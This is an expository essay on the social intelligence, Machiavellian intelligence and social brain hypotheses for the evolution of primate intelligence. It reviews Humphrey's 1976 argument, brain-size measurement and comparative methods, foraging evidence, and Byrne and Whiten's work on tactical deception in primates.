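# The social brain and Machiavellian intelligence hypotheses on the origins of general intelligence

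## What do these hypotheses claim, and what were they meant to explain?

The social intelligence hypothesis is the claim that the demands of social life were a main cause of the evolution of intelligence. Its supporters apply it mostly to primates, the order that includes lemurs, monkeys, apes and humans. Many primates live for years among the same companions, compete with them for food and mates, and also need their help. The psychologist Nicholas Humphrey gave the idea its best-known early statement in 1976. Two later versions are the Machiavellian intelligence hypothesis of Richard Byrne and Andrew Whiten, psychologists who study primates, and the social brain hypothesis of the evolutionary psychologist Robin Dunbar.

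All of these hypotheses try to explain why primates have such large brains when brains use so much energy. *The Social Brain Hypothesis* (Dunbar, 1998) points out that the adult human brain makes up about 2% of the body's weight but uses about 20% of its energy intake. Gram for gram, that is roughly twelve times what the rest of the body uses. *Both Diet and Sociality Affect Primate Brain-Size Evolution* (Grabowski, Kopperud and colleagues, 2022) puts the brain's share of resting metabolism at about 52% in infants, with a peak of about 66% later in childhood. Natural selection should shrink such an organ unless its benefits make up for the energy it uses. Yet primates have larger brains for their body size than other mammals, even though the daily tasks of many primates look quite ordinary. Chimpanzees that fish for termites and capuchin monkeys that crack nuts may well face hard problems.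 But leaf-eating monkeys have large brains too, and Dunbar argued that a few special cases cannot explain a feature of the whole order.

Writers on the subject tend to mix up several questions: why primates have larger brains than other mammals, why some primates have larger brains than others, why apes outdo monkeys at certain tasks, and why humans outdo all other animals. These questions may have different answers. Brain size is also only a proxy for intelligence, which is what Humphrey and the earlier writers wanted to explain.

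### The older view and its first critics

Until the 1980s, most researchers assumed that intelligence evolved to deal with the physical world. Byrne's *Machiavellian Intelligence retrospective* lists the tasks they had in mind: finding and getting at food, remembering safe places, and noticing signs of danger. Kenneth Oakley labelled the version for human evolution "Man the tool maker" in 1949. On this account, complex societies were a by-product of intelligence that had evolved for physical tasks.

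Michael Chance and Allan Mead broke with this view in 1953. Struck by how male baboons manoeuvre around one another, they suggested that such social challenges might select for greater intelligence in general.

Alison Jolly's 1966 argument rested on lemurs, which belong to a separate branch of the primates from monkeys and apes. Some lemurs live in societies of the usual primate type and learn from one another, but Jolly saw none of the monkeys' skill with objects in them. A primate society can therefore exist without technical intelligence, so technical intelligence cannot have produced it. Jolly proposed instead that the rudiments of primate society preceded the growth of intelligence, made it possible, and shaped its form.

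The argument has gaps. It treats living lemurs as a guide to the ancestors of monkeys, although lemurs have been evolving for just as long. It also gives an order of events, which doesn't establish that one caused another. Later evidence has weakened the premise about objects too. In *How Prosimian Primates Represent Tools*, Santos, Mahajan and Barnes (2005) gave two lemur species a choice of canes for pulling in out-of-reach food, and the animals learned the task as quickly as other primates do. Jolly's field observation can stand, because using a cane that an experimenter has set out is easier than picking up objects unprompted. But the result does mean that lemurs can't be called incapable with tools.

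A decade later, Humphrey approached the question from the opposite direction, starting with captive monkeys whose laboratory skills seemed to exceed anything their natural surroundings required.

### Three hypotheses with overlapping names

| Hypothesis | Pressure it proposes | What is supposed to grow | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social intelligence (the general claim) | Life among other intelligent animals, as rivals and as partners | Intelligence, and in the early statements general intelligence | Solitary species that are as intelligent as comparable social ones |
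| Machiavellian intelligence | Manoeuvring among group members by alliance, reconciliation and deception, for the individual's own benefit | Social knowledge, memory and fast learning; on some readings general intelligence | Species that manoeuvre in these ways but learn and remember no better than comparable species that do not |
| Social brain | Keeping a large, bonded group together | The brain, above all the neocortex | No link between brain size and group size across species, after allowance for other causes and for shared descent |

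In 1998 Dunbar treated "social brain hypothesis" as a newer and more popular name for the Machiavellian intelligence hypothesis. By 2017 the two names referred to different ideas. Dunbar and Shultz (2017), in *Why are there so many explanations for primate brain evolution?*, counted five distinct social hypotheses and argued against the Machiavellian one. They reasoned that animals would have no reason to stay in a group whose members robbed and cheated them. A loose herd would also supply enough victims, so deer and antelope that gather on rich pasture should have large brains and Machiavellian habits, but they have neither.

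Byrne holds that the hypothesis never covered such herds. Manoeuvring requires animals that know one another as individuals and treat each other differently according to kinship, friendship and past help, and animals drawn together by fresh grass have no such relationships. This answers the counterexample of the deer. It does not explain why groups hold together, but Humphrey had taken group living as given, with protection from predators as one likely reason for it.

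Part of the confusion comes from the word "Machiavellian", which many readers take to mean only competition and trickery. In *Celebrating the Continued Importance of "Machiavellian Intelligence" Thirty Years On*, Hopper, van de Waal and Caldwell (2018) call this a common misconception, since the hypothesis also covers cooperation. They attribute some of the shift towards the other two names to this misconception.

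### Main cause or one cause, general ability or social module

Researchers who accept "the social intelligence hypothesis" can still disagree about nearly everything that would test it. They may differ on how much social life is supposed to explain. If it was the primary driver of intelligence wherever intelligence evolved, one clear exception refutes the hypothesis. Octopuses, squid and cuttlefish seem to be that exception. They have some of the largest brains for their body size of any invertebrates, and most of them live alone and die young. In *Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods*, Basava, Bendixen and colleagues (2026) compared 79 species and found larger brains in those that live in shallow water or on the sea floor, but no association between brain size and measures of sociality. This counts against the claim that large brains always need a social cause,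 but doesn't affect the narrower claim about primates.

The weaker reading, that social life is one cause among several, is easy to reconcile with findings of this sort. That is also a flaw, because unless its supporters state how much of the variation social life should explain, and compared with which other causes, it is hard to see what result could count against it.

Even under the strong reading, the original cause can be ecological. Dunbar (2026), in *Evolutionary lags in the primate brain size/body size relationship revisited*, now favours an account in which predation risk selects for larger groups, and larger groups select for larger brains because coordinating them takes a lot of thinking. In this account, brains can grow much larger only in species that also move to a diet richer in fruit. The immediate pressure on the brain is social, but it results from predation, which is an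 ecological pressure. Some of the disagreement over "social or ecological" is therefore about which of these steps to count as the cause.

The other ambiguity is whether social life produced a general ability, useful on all sorts of problems, or a module, a specialised mechanism for dealing with other animals that does little for anything else. Hopper and colleagues report that Whiten and Byrne found three separate claims in Humphrey's essay: that animals in complex societies have evolved mental adaptations for handling them, that social complexity selects for greater general intelligence, and that it selects for more sophisticated social cognition. The first is compatible with either of the others. If social complexity raises general intelligence, sociable species should do well at puzzles with no social content, such as latches and hidden food, but they should not stand out at these if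 it improves only social cognition. Chance and Mead, Jolly and Humphrey all wrote of intelligence in general.

The claim that the ability is general is more ambitious, and the source of such an ability is harder to trace. If an animal is good at many things, Byrne asks, how could anyone tell which of them drove the improvement? Social and physical skills are also hard to separate. When a young animal learns a feeding technique by watching a companion, the skill could be classified as either. The choice of species to compare matters too. If the fairly solitary orangutan consistently outperforms the highly social baboon, this counts against the hypothesis if researchers compare all primates, but perhaps not if they compare apes only with other apes. After thirty years, Byrne concluded that different researchers had made opposite choices on each of these points.

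### How researchers measure brains

No single intelligence test works across species, so most of the evidence concerns brains. Absolute brain size is simply the brain's volume. It rises with body size, and the relationship, which biologists call allometric scaling, follows a power law:

brain size = a × (body mass)^b

On logarithmic axes this power law becomes a straight line with slope b. Grabowski and colleagues estimated b for primates at 0.56, with a plausible range of 0.50 to 0.62. Doubling body mass then predicts a brain 2^0.56, or about 1.47, times as large (1.41 to 1.54 across the range), so the brain's share of body mass falls by about a quarter. Brain weight as a percentage of body weight is therefore a poor way to compare animals of different sizes, because it tends to be higher in small animals simply because they are small.

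Relative brain size is how far a species falls above or below the line. Suppose the heavier species in the example has a brain 1.8 times as large as its lighter cousin's, when the line predicts 1.47. Its brain is then 22% larger than expected. The ratio of observed to expected size, here 1.22, is the encephalization quotient, and the same gap on the logarithmic scale is the residual. Body mass alone accounts for around 80% of the variation in primate brain size, according to Grabowski and colleagues, so studies of relative size concern only the remaining fifth or so.

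One line may not fit every group, because related species can lie along parallel lines at different heights, which biologists call grades. Grabowski and colleagues found good support for two jumps between grades among primates, one near the origin of monkeys and apes and one within the monkeys of the Americas. Dunbar warns that a single line drawn through several grades is too flat and can even slope the wrong way.

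Researchers disagree about whether absolute or relative brain size has more to do with intelligence. Byrne argues for absolute size, because a computer's power depends on how many components it has. If two species both have brains 20% larger than expected for their body size, their encephalization quotients are identical. But if the expected volumes are 50 and 400 cubic centimetres, the first species has 10 cubic centimetres to spare and the second has 80. To Byrne, relative size shows how much of its resources a species devotes to its brain, and so how strong the selection was, but it is a much weaker guide to what the brain can do. Harry Jerison, who devised the quotient, had argued for relative size because a large body needs more brain just to run it, and only the surplus is free for thinking. Both arguments have some force, and researchers still use both measures.

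Dunbar preferred to measure brain size by the neocortex ratio, which is the volume of the neocortex divided by the volume of the rest of the brain. The neocortex is the layered outer sheet of the mammalian brain, which scientists associate with reasoning. It takes up between 50% and 80% of the brain in primates, which corresponds to ratios between 1 and 4. Dunbar chose the ratio mainly because the neocortex accounts for most of the expansion of the primate brain, and because body size is an unreliable baseline, since it can change quickly in evolution while the brain stays much the same. He also chose it because iticted group size best. When he entered nine measures of brain size into one analysis of 24 species of monkeys and apes, only the ratio significantly predicted group size. Choosing a measure because it fits the hypothesis being tested is questionable, although Dunbar also reported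 that the other measures gave nearly the same results when he tested them separately.

Another weakness of the ratio is that it doesn't correct for size, though it appears to. The anthropologist Stout (2018) notes in *Human Brain Evolution* that the ratio rises closely with total brain size, which rises with body size, so large-bodied primates tend to have high ratios. This is harmless if absolute brain size is what matters for thinking. But body size also correlates with group size in all but the largest primates, and no one knows quite why. Stout adds that different ways of scaling give different results, and that there is no clear theoretical reason to prefer one.

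### Shared descent and shared ability

Related species are not independent evidence, because they may share traits inherited from a common ancestor. Imagine ten related monkey species with large brains and large groups, and ten related lemur species with small brains and small groups. A graph of all twenty shows a strong correlation, yet the whole pattern could come from just two ancestors, one for the monkeys and one for the lemurs. Phylogenetic comparison uses statistical methods that account for this shared ancestry. With the method of independent contrasts, researchers compare close relatives to see whether the one with the larger group also has the larger brain. A later method, phylogenetic generalized least squares, keeps the species as data points but assumes that two species will be more alike the more evolutionary history they share.

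Grabowski and colleagues think the usual form of the later method is wrong for this question because it assumes that a species adapts to a new way of life immediately. In their model, brain size moves towards an optimum at a rate α. After a time t, a fraction e^(−αt) of the original gap remains, so half of it has closed after ln 2/α. In one of their analyses, this half-life was 67% of the 73-million-year primate tree, or about 49 million years. The estimate is imprecise, and anything from about 23 million years upwards fits. But if it is even roughly right, a species that recently changed its diet or society will still have a brain suited to its earlier way of life, and a comparison that ignores this history can easily miss a real cause.

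General intelligence needs to be defined without reference to brains, as an ability that helps across many unlike tasks. Researchers infer it when animals that do well on one task tend to do well on the others. They give many animals many tasks and calculate the correlation between each pair of tasks. If every correlation is positive, factor analysis can summarise them with a single quantity, usually written *g*. A task's loading is how closely scores on it follow *g*. If two tasks have nothing in common except *g*, the correlation between them equals the product of their loadings, so loadings of 0.6 and 0.5 give a correlation of 0.30.

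A general factor, *g*, summarises correlations between performance on different tasks but does not identify their cause. The same correlations could arise if bolder or healthier animals did better on every task. A *g* found among individuals of one species shows that some of them do better overall than others, but a hypothesis about why species differ needs evidence that some species do better overall, which comes from a *g* found across species averages.

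### The rival explanations

The social explanation has four main competitors. Dietary explanations hold that the hard problem was getting food: fruit is scattered and soon gone, and termites and kernels have to be dug or cracked out, so an animal that lives on them needs memory and skill. Energy explanations hold that brains grow as large as the diet, the metabolism or the mother's spare energy can support. Life-history explanations tie large brains to slow growth and long lives, since a brain that takes years to develop can make up for the delay by helping the animal survive bad times. Cultural explanations, which Muthukrishna and colleagues turned into a formal model in *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis*, hold that large brains are an advantage because they store useful knowledge, much of it learned from others.

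Dunbar argued that energy supply is a constraint on brain size rather than a cause of large brains. Species do not evolve large brains merely because they have the energy to support them, so they must have some other reason to overcome the constraint. This is right as an account of why large brains are useful, but less convincing as an account of why species differ. If nearly every primate would benefit from a larger brain and only some can meet its energy needs, then that ability explains why their brains differ in size.

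The competing hypotheses are also hard to distinguish using the data, because brain size, body size, lifespan, range, diet and sociality all vary together across primates. Stout observes that when variables are correlated like this, the one researchers have measured most accurately tends to be the best predictor, whether or not it is the cause. Group size is a crude index of social complexity, but it is much easier to measure than the difficulty of finding food.

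## Why did Humphrey think social life demands more intelligence than making a living?

In *The social function of intellect*, Humphrey (1976) based his argument on field reports, his own observations of gorillas and monkeys, and a few analogies. He used no brain measurements.

Humphrey defined intelligence broadly, as changing behaviour on the basis of valid inference from evidence, so he separated it into two levels. Low-level intelligence is expecting something because similar things happened in similar circumstances before, as when a monkey goes back to the tree where it found figs last week. High-level or "creative" intelligence is working out that something will happen because a new combination of events implies it. He thought the low level was common throughout the animal kingdom, while the high level was typical mainly of monkeys and apes. In his essay, he asks what the high level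 is for.

### The argument from surplus intelligence

Humphrey opened with a story about Henry Ford, who supposedly sent inspectors round America's scrapyards to find out which parts of the Model T never failed. The kingpins always had years of life left, so Ford ordered future ones to be made worse. Humphrey thought natural selection similarly trims any ability that exceeds what an animal's life requires. Apes seemed to be an exception. They reasoned impressively in the laboratory, but he had never heard of a wild chimpanzee using its full reasoning powers on a practical problem that mattered to its survival. During two months in the Virunga mountains of central Africa, he watched gorillas that had plenty of food and few predators, and did little except eat, sleep and play. Humphrey reasoned that if selection leaves no surplus, these animals must need their intelligence for something else.

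Alfred Russel Wallace, who discovered natural selection independently of Darwin, posed almost the same puzzle about humans in 1870. According to Pinker (2010) in *The Cognitive Niche*, Wallace thought that a brain slightly larger than a gorilla's would have been enough for people living as "savages", and concluded that a superior intelligence had guided human evolution. *The evolution of language by sexual selection* also starts from the view that human intelligence goes far beyond the needs of life on the savannah, but explains this by mate choice. Writers have drawn three different explanations from the same premise (a guiding intelligence, mate choice and social life), so it shows at most that the usual list of uses for intelligence is incomplete. Humphrey needed other evidence to show that the missing use is social.

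The premise is only partly right. Selection removes an ability if it has drawbacks and animals with a little less of it leave more offspring. Brains certainly have drawbacks. Besides their energy use, Pinker mentions the compromises in the female pelvis, the risk of injury at birth and in falls, and the harm that mutations and parasites can do to such a complex organ. But selection can be slow. If primate brains adapt at anything like the pace Grabowski and colleagues estimated, a species could keep intelligence it no longer needs for tens of millions of years.

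An ability can also seem unused because an animal rarely needs it. *Old and New Approaches to Animal Cognition* describes the cognitive buffer hypothesis, according to which large brains are worth having because they help animals respond to unusual or novel challenges. An ape might need all its intelligence only in the worst year of a decade, and a visitor who stays for two months would probably not see it used. Humphrey remarked that someone watching Einstein through field glasses might have concluded that he had a humdrum mind. He meant that Einstein did not need his genius for everyday affairs, but the example also shows that such watching reveals little about what a mind is for.

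Not every laboratory feat needs its own use in the wild. Humphrey's conclusion depends on this, because he thought an ability that evolved for social life also lets apes solve an experimenter's puzzles. But an ability that evolved for finding food might let them solve those puzzles just as well, and he could rule that out only by showing that finding food is easy.

### Is finding food as easy as he thought?

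Humphrey accepted that practical invention helps animals survive, but he asked how clever an animal has to be before extra cleverness stops helping. Even Einstein, he wrote, could not get more than 100% at O-level, the exam that English pupils then took at about 16. If a moderately intelligent ape already forages as well as possible, foraging can't select for greater intelligence.

Humphrey's main evidence was that apes learn their techniques and rarely work them out by reasoning. The chimpanzee researcher Teleki had tried fishing for termites and found no way to predict which probe would work, where to insert it or how to move it. He had to learn by trial and error, or by copying an experienced chimpanzee called Leakey. People in northern Zaire brought termites to the surface by beating on the mounds with sticks, which sounds like rain. Humphrey thought this trick was more likely discovered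 by lucky accident than by reasoning, and that later users learned it from others. He also suggested that technique can substitute for intelligence. The chimpanzees at Gombe in Tanzania, who have many techniques, may have less need to be inventive than the baboons living beside them.

The gorillas turned out to be a poor example of animals that live simply. They eat leaves protected by stings, tiny hooks and spines. *Complex Leaf-Gathering Skills of Mountain Gorillas* reports that they prepare these leaves with delicate, coordinated movements of both hands. Each animal had its own preferred movements, and all but one of the weaned animals had mastered the whole process. Byrne, Corp and Byrne (2001), in *Estimating the Complexity of Animal Behaviour*, studied 38 gorillas eating thistles and found similarly elaborate, multi-stage procedures.

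A complicated skill need not come from reasoning, though, and researchers disagree about how gorillas acquire theirs. Byrne had proposed that they imitate the overall order of the steps. In *An Experimental Study of Nettle Feeding in Captive Gorillas*, Tennie, Hedwig and colleagues (2008) gave nettles to twelve captive gorillas. All of them, including one that had never encountered nettles, used the same general technique, which suggests that a gorilla can arrive at it without copying. However, *Local traditions in gorilla manual skill* reports that a captive group in Kent and the wild gorillas of Rwanda deal with the stings in consistently different ways, as one would expect if gorillas learn from companions. Neither result shows a gorilla working out the procedure in advance. Humphrey was wrong about how simple the gorillas' lives were, but he may still have been right that they do not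 need creative intelligence to get their food.

Chimpanzees are harder for Humphrey to explain. In the Goualougo Triangle, in the Republic of Congo, they take termites from mounds with a flexible probe, but to reach underground nests they must first punch a tunnel with a stout stick. *Planning abilities of wild chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes troglodytes) in tool-using contexts* (Musgrave, Koni and colleagues, 2023) examined 337 cases in which it was clear how a chimpanzee had obtained a tool. The chimpanzees usually brought probes with them to termite nests. On seven occasions they brought both tools to an underground nest, and they never brought a stout stick to a mound, where they had no use for it. They seem to have had a particular kind of nest in mind before they got there. But the cameras had a narrow view, so it was often unclear whether a chimpanzee had seen the nest before it chose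 its tools.

Finding fruit is also harder than it looks. Janmaat (2019) reports in *What animals do not do or fail to find* that in some chimpanzee territories, trees with ripe fruit are 17 times rarer than trees with unripe fruit. Her team followed five females in the Taï forest of Ivory Coast for 275 days and noted each time one looked up into an empty tree. Such a tree has no fruit to see or smell, so looking up into it shows what the chimpanzee expected. The females were more likely to check empty trees of species whose trees tend to fruit at the same time, even after Janmaat allowed for how common fruiting trees of each species were. They apparently knew that some species are more worth checking than others.

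Humphrey could reply that this is still low-level intelligence, an expectation built up from past cases. An experiment by Dekleva, Dufour and colleagues (2011), reported in *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) Fail a What-Where-When Task*, gives him some support. They hid two foods that disappeared at different rates and let chimpanzees choose a hiding place up to five hours later. To choose well, the chimpanzees had to combine which food was where with how long it had been there. The chimpanzees failed, and found food through simpler associations with places. But even if foraging mostly requires memory and patience, it can still shape the mind. Rosati, in *Foraging Cognition*, reports that chimpanzees remember where food is hidden better than bonobos do and wait longer for a larger reward. The two species have the same basic social structure, but chimpanzees depend more on scattered fruit.

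The claim that foraging is easy is false for humans. Humphrey wrote that he had not heard of a "Bushman", meaning one of the hunter-gatherers of southern Africa, using his full powers of inference on a practical problem. *!Kung knowledge of animal behavior* (Blurton Jones and Konner, 1976), published the same year, describes hunters from one of these peoples doing so. One man was tracking a gemsbok, a large antelope, that he believed had passed that morning. After about twenty minutes he found a mouse's track inside one of the hoofprints and gave up. Mice are active at night, so the gemsbok must have passed during the night and was too far ahead. On another hunt, blood high up on the grass suggested that a zebra was wounded high on its body. Then one of the men showed that the zebra had pressed the grass down and bled on it from a foot, and that the grass had sprung back up. These are inferences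 from new combinations of events, which is how Humphrey defined creative intelligence.

Pinker gives the example of Yanomamö hunters in the Amazon who had filled an armadillo's burrow with smoke and dug several holes without finding the animal. One hunter then tied a knot in a vine and twirled it down the tunnel while the others put their ears to the ground. They dug where they heard the knot and found the armadillo at once. Pinker also cites figures showing that men in hunter-gatherer societies produce less food than they eat until they are 18, and produce most at 32. Hunting evidently takes a long time to learn, which fits both Humphrey's emphasis on knowledge and Pinker's on reasoning.

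These hunters also worked in groups, argued about the evidence and told stories about their hunts in the evening. The philosopher Sterelny's central claim in *Social Intelligence, Human Intelligence and Niche Construction* is that human ancestors created a social way of foraging and then adapted to it. If so, there may be no way to say how much of human intelligence evolved for social life and how much for getting food.

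### Society as a school, and as a game of chess

Humphrey proposed that the chief role of creative intellect is to hold society together. He illustrated the opposite view with Robinson Crusoe, alone on an island and surviving by practical skill. Humphrey thought life became really difficult for Crusoe when Man Friday turned up. The idea had come to him at a laboratory near Cambridge, where he worried that monkeys in bare cages would grow dull with nothing to explore. Then he noticed that they had each other to explore. An infant was pestering its mother, and a female was trying to sidle up to an old male who was grooming another female.

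Humphrey argued that young apes need to learn a great deal about food and places, and can do so only if others protect them while they experiment and there are experienced animals to copy. He called society a "polytechnic school" for this reason. Selection would favour a longer childhood and keeping older animals in the group. But such a group brings together dependants, carers, siblings, cousins and grandparents, who all have different interests. Food sometimes runs short and mates often do, so quarrels break out, and each animal has its own reasons for joining in or breaking them up. To do well, an animal has to get the better of its companions without wrecking the group it depends on.

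Humphrey thought this explained why humans are more intelligent than chimpanzees, and chimpanzees more intelligent than monkeys, since childhood and the overlap of generations are longest in humans and shortest in monkeys. A ranking of only three groups is weak evidence, however, because many other traits, such as lifespan, follow the same order.

Humphrey argued that social life demands more intelligence than making a living because other members of the group respond to what an animal does. A social animal works from evidence that is ambiguous, soon out of date, and altered by its own actions. Humphrey compared this to chess, in which a player must consider several possible replies to each move, and then several replies to each of those. With three possibilities at every turn, looking four turns ahead means considering 81 sequences. An animal can learn to fish for termites by rote, but it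 cannot learn every possible sequence of social moves that way.

Prey also respond to a hunter, but Pinker's account of hunting suggests why companions are harder opponents. People can devise a new trap within a day, while their prey mostly have to evolve a defence against it. A companion of equal intelligence can work out a response immediately.

Living with others can also make life simpler. *The coevolution of cognition and sociality* points out that the social environment reduces uncertainty as well as creating it, because animals can use information that others produce. Humphrey's school is one example, though he focused on what it adds to the social problem and paid little attention to how much thinking it might save.

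A bigger weakness is that he judged foraging and social life by different standards. He dismissed foraging because no one had seen a wild ape reasoning creatively about it, but he gave no field example of an ape reasoning several moves ahead about its companions. Even if social life rewards deep calculation, as chess does, a monkey might get by with a few rules, such as giving way to larger animals and staying near its mother's allies. Humphrey admitted that the scientific study of social interaction had not got far, so his comparison rested on how hard social life looked.

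### The ratchet and what would stop it

As chimpanzees become cleverer, their rivals become harder to outwit, but fishing termites from a mound gets no harder. If outwitting others leads to more offspring, any heritable trait that makes an animal better at it will spread. Average intelligence then rises, so an animal needs still more to get ahead. Humphrey called this an evolutionary "ratchet" and compared it to a self-winding watch. He thought it would stop when the body could support no more intelligence or, more likely, when settling a social argument took too much time.

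Humphrey argued that an animal that spends all morning socialising must be at least twice as productive in the afternoon. If social life takes up a fraction s of the working day, the animal must be 1/(1 − s) times as productive in the remaining time to get the same amount of food. That means a third more productive if socialising takes a quarter of the day, and four times as productive if it takes three quarters. Complex societies should therefore evolve only where better techniques greatly increase the food an animal gets from its work. Humphrey noted that the Gombe chimpanzees became much less sociable in a year of poor harvest, and guessed that they could not spare the time.

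Humphrey also used this to explain why only some social species became so clever. Human ancestors moved into the savanna, where technical knowledge kept bringing benefits, so they could support ever longer schooling and the complicated society that came with it. Technical knowledge should bring little benefit in the open sea, so he had to leave dolphins and whales as an unexplained exception.

The answer is coherent, but it implies that the environment determines how far the ratchet turns. It is also hard to test without some measure of how useful technique is in each habitat. Baboons live in large groups on the savanna too, so Humphrey would have to say that they lacked the techniques to profit from it. Sterelny objects to explaining human intelligence by outside changes alone, because such changes affect many lineages and only one became human. He agrees with Humphrey that human ancestors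 largely created the conditions to which they then adapted, but he thinks the ecological environment went on selecting throughout. It is also uncertain whether the savanna was the important setting. *Network Neuroscience and the Adapted Mind* lists rival hypotheses that emphasize woodland or the speed at which habitats changed.

Humphrey also overstated the case when he wrote that there can be no going back. Selection favours greater intelligence only while the advantage of being cleverer than one's neighbours outweighs the burden of feeding a larger brain. If everyone becomes cleverer together, nobody is any further ahead, but each animal has a larger brain to feed. Competition could stall early in one species and continue in another, and working out when each would happen requires a formal model, which Humphrey did not have. *Selection shapes diverse animal minds* notes that evolution can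 also take different paths in different species, because animals change their social environment when they change how they handle their relationships.

### Sympathy

Humphrey thought the comparison with chess left out an important factor, sympathy, by which he meant a tendency to identify with a partner and so share the partner's goals to some extent. A good chess player is selfish and plays only to win, whereas social animals temper their selfishness with sympathy. He suspected that sympathy, and the morality that grows out of it, helps animals survive and reproduce, though he admitted that no one had worked out its role in detail.

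Humphrey didn't give numbers, but a simple example shows how sympathy could change an animal's choice. Suppose that an animal values its companion's gains and losses at some fraction w of its own. If it takes a piece of food, it will gain 3 units and the companion will lose 5. If w is 0, as in chess, it takes the food. If w is 0.5, it still takes the food, because 3 − 2.5 leaves a gain of 0.5. If w is 0.7, 3 − 3.5 is a loss of 0.5, so it leaves the food alone. The animal is equally skilled at predicting its companion in each case. Sympathy in this sense is a motive, and an animal could be very good at reading others without having any.

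This part of the essay is hard to reconcile with the ratchet. If outwitting others brings more offspring, an animal that enjoys its companions' sympathy and feels none in return should do best, and sympathy should die out. Humphrey's reply was that every member's success depends on the group holding together, but a cheat also benefits when the group holds together. The National Humanities Center's *The Evolved Apprentice* (2010) offers a better answer for early humans. They gained a lot by working together, but individuals were tempted to take a share without contributing fully, so cooperators had to watch for cheats. If vigilant partners avoid or punish cheats, sympathy can be an advantage. Cooperation then selects for intelligence too, since people need it to judge whom to trust.

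### Science, and bargaining with things that cannot bargain

According to Humphrey, the intelligence that evolved for dealing with companions later produced kinship systems, myth and religion, and eventually philosophy and science. Civilisation is too recent to have changed the human brain much, so scientists must be using abilities that evolved for something else. He expected those abilities to still reflect their origin. In a social exchange, the problem changes as a person tries to solve it, and the other party may give way. People used to this will tend to look for the same flexibility in problems that lack it.

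Prayer and sacrifice are his plainest examples, since in both people openly try to bargain with nature. He saw the same habit in the roulette player who keeps betting on red because red keeps losing, as if the wheel would eventually respond to persistence. He also saw it in the psychologist Peter Wason's experiments, where people asked to discover a mathematical rule tended to substitute their own, and one protested that rules are relative.

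Mistakenly applying social intelligence to things that aren't social can be productive. A gardener adjusts to how the plants grow, and the plants grow according to what the gardener does, much like a simple social relationship. Potters and smelters interact with their materials in a similar way. Humphrey suggested that agriculture and chemistry may have begun with the "fortunate misapplication of social intelligence".

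Most of these examples have other explanations. The roulette player may believe that short runs of chance must even out, which is an error about probability rather than a form of bargaining. Humphrey made no comparison that could distinguish between these explanations. Liebenberg (2013) offers a rival account of the origin of science in *The Origin of Science*, arguing that it may have begun with tracking animals. The !Kung hunters are good evidence for this, because they dropped a hypothesis when the tracks contradicted it and were careful to distinguish what they had seen from what they had only heard.

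Yet the same hunters are some of the best evidence for the bias Humphrey described. When Blurton Jones and Konner asked why lions bury the intestines of their prey, the men said they did not know, but suggested that the lions might be keeping meat from the vultures. Withholding food is a serious offence among the !Kung. The hunters reasoned strictly about what an animal had done, but used human motives to explain why. This did them little harm, because animals do resemble people in some ways. Blurton Jones and Konner thought that such a theory might be adequate for hunting, or even better. The !Kung evidence therefore fits a modest version of Humphrey's claim, in which social thinking supplies people's first guesses about causes. It doesn't show that the hunters' skill at testing those guesses had a social origin.

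### Wolves, orang-utans and a social robot

In a postscript, Humphrey acknowledged that Jolly had anticipated several of his points, and asked how anyone could test his thesis. It requires species with more complex societies to have more intelligent members. He named two possible exceptions. Wolves may have a complex society without being especially intelligent, while orang-utans may be intelligent despite having a simple society. He admitted that it was as easy to find excuses for such cases as to find examples in favour. Orang-utans might have inherited their intelligence from more sociable ancestors, or wolf society might be simpler than it looks. Without agreed measures of social complexity and intelligence, nobody could show that these were only excuses.

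Humphrey wanted a laboratory test of social skill. The animal would have a goal that it could reach only by adapting its strategy to conditions that kept changing, partly because of its own behaviour. Its partner could be a "social robot", a computer-controlled machine that behaves in a roughly social way, though he guessed that the animal would treat it as a living thing. If his theory was right, the test would also measure high-level intelligence, and the animals that managed the robot best would also be the best at reasoning.

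A good score on this test would be hard to interpret, because flexible thinking helps with any task that keeps changing, whether or not the animal sees it as social. The experiment would need a second device that changed just as often, but regardless of what the animal did. If species with complex societies did better only with the responsive device, their advantage would be in dealing with partners, not in general ability.

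## What did Byrne and Whiten mean by Machiavellian intelligence, and do primates show it?

Humphrey compared social life to chess, but he had no field example of an ape thinking several moves ahead. Byrne and Whiten looked for such evidence. Their edited book *Machiavellian Intelligence* (1988) reprinted the essays by Chance and Mead, Jolly and Humphrey, and added new work on how monkeys and apes form alliances, understand each other's relationships and deceive one another. Thirty years later, Hopper and colleagues reported that the book had more than 3,000 citations but remarkably few researchers had formally tested its hypotheses.

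The name goes back to the primatologist Frans de Waal, who used quotations from Machiavelli in *Chimpanzee Politics* (1982) to explain how captive chimpanzees chose their allies. In Byrne's summary, Machiavelli advised a would-be prince to be friendly, cooperative and generous until it benefited him to stop.

### Friendly behaviour with selfish benefits

Machiavellian intelligence, in Byrne and Whiten's sense, includes cooperation as well as retaliation. Monkeys in Africa and Asia groom unrelated companions, who later help them in fights. If two friends fall out, one of them soon makes a friendly approach, which usually repairs the friendship. If a high-ranking monkey bullies another, a relative of the victim may attack one of the bully's lower-ranking relatives, which Byrne calls a sort of vendetta.

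Coercion is also Machiavellian. Hopper and colleagues describe a drinking fountain that Schweinfurth and colleagues gave to chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Zambia. The buttons that released the juice were three metres from the spout, so no chimpanzee could press and drink at the same time. A 24-year-old male called Bobby made two youngsters, aged four and six, press the buttons while he drank.

These behaviours all help the animal or its relatives survive and reproduce, whatever the animal's motives. A monkey may groom a friend out of simple affection and still gain an ally. Byrne therefore distinguishes the hypothesis from the human personality trait that psychologists call Machiavellianism, the ability to set aside conventional morality and emotion to manipulate people better. He also has doubts about "social intelligence" as a substitute name, because it makes it easy to forget that the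 benefits are selfish.

The label covered so many behaviours that Byrne and Whiten needed one they could recognise and compare across species. They chose deception, which they called a "particularly sensitive yardstick". Byrne thinks genes strongly channel habits that whole species share, such as making up after fights. Deception turns up only in certain individuals, and its form varies even within a species, so it is more likely to reflect what an animal has learned or worked out for itself. But choosing deception also helped create the impression that the hypothesis was about trickery.

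### What counts as tactical deception

Whiten and Byrne (1988), in *Tactical deception in primates*, repeat their 1985 definition of tactical deception. The act must come from the animal's normal repertoire. The animal must use it deceptively only rarely, and in different contexts from the honest version, which it uses often. Another animal that knows the actor must be likely to misread the act, and the actor must benefit.

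In one example from their own baboon observations, a young male attacked a juvenile, whose screams brought several adults running over the hill. The attacker stood on his hind legs and stared across the valley, as baboons do when they have spotted a predator or another troop. The adults stopped, looked the same way and left him alone. The observers searched the valley with binoculars and found nothing.

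The definition excludes camouflage, because a moth that looks like bark cannot switch the resemblance on when it helps. An act meets the definition if it misleads a companion and benefits the actor, whether or not the actor intended to deceive.

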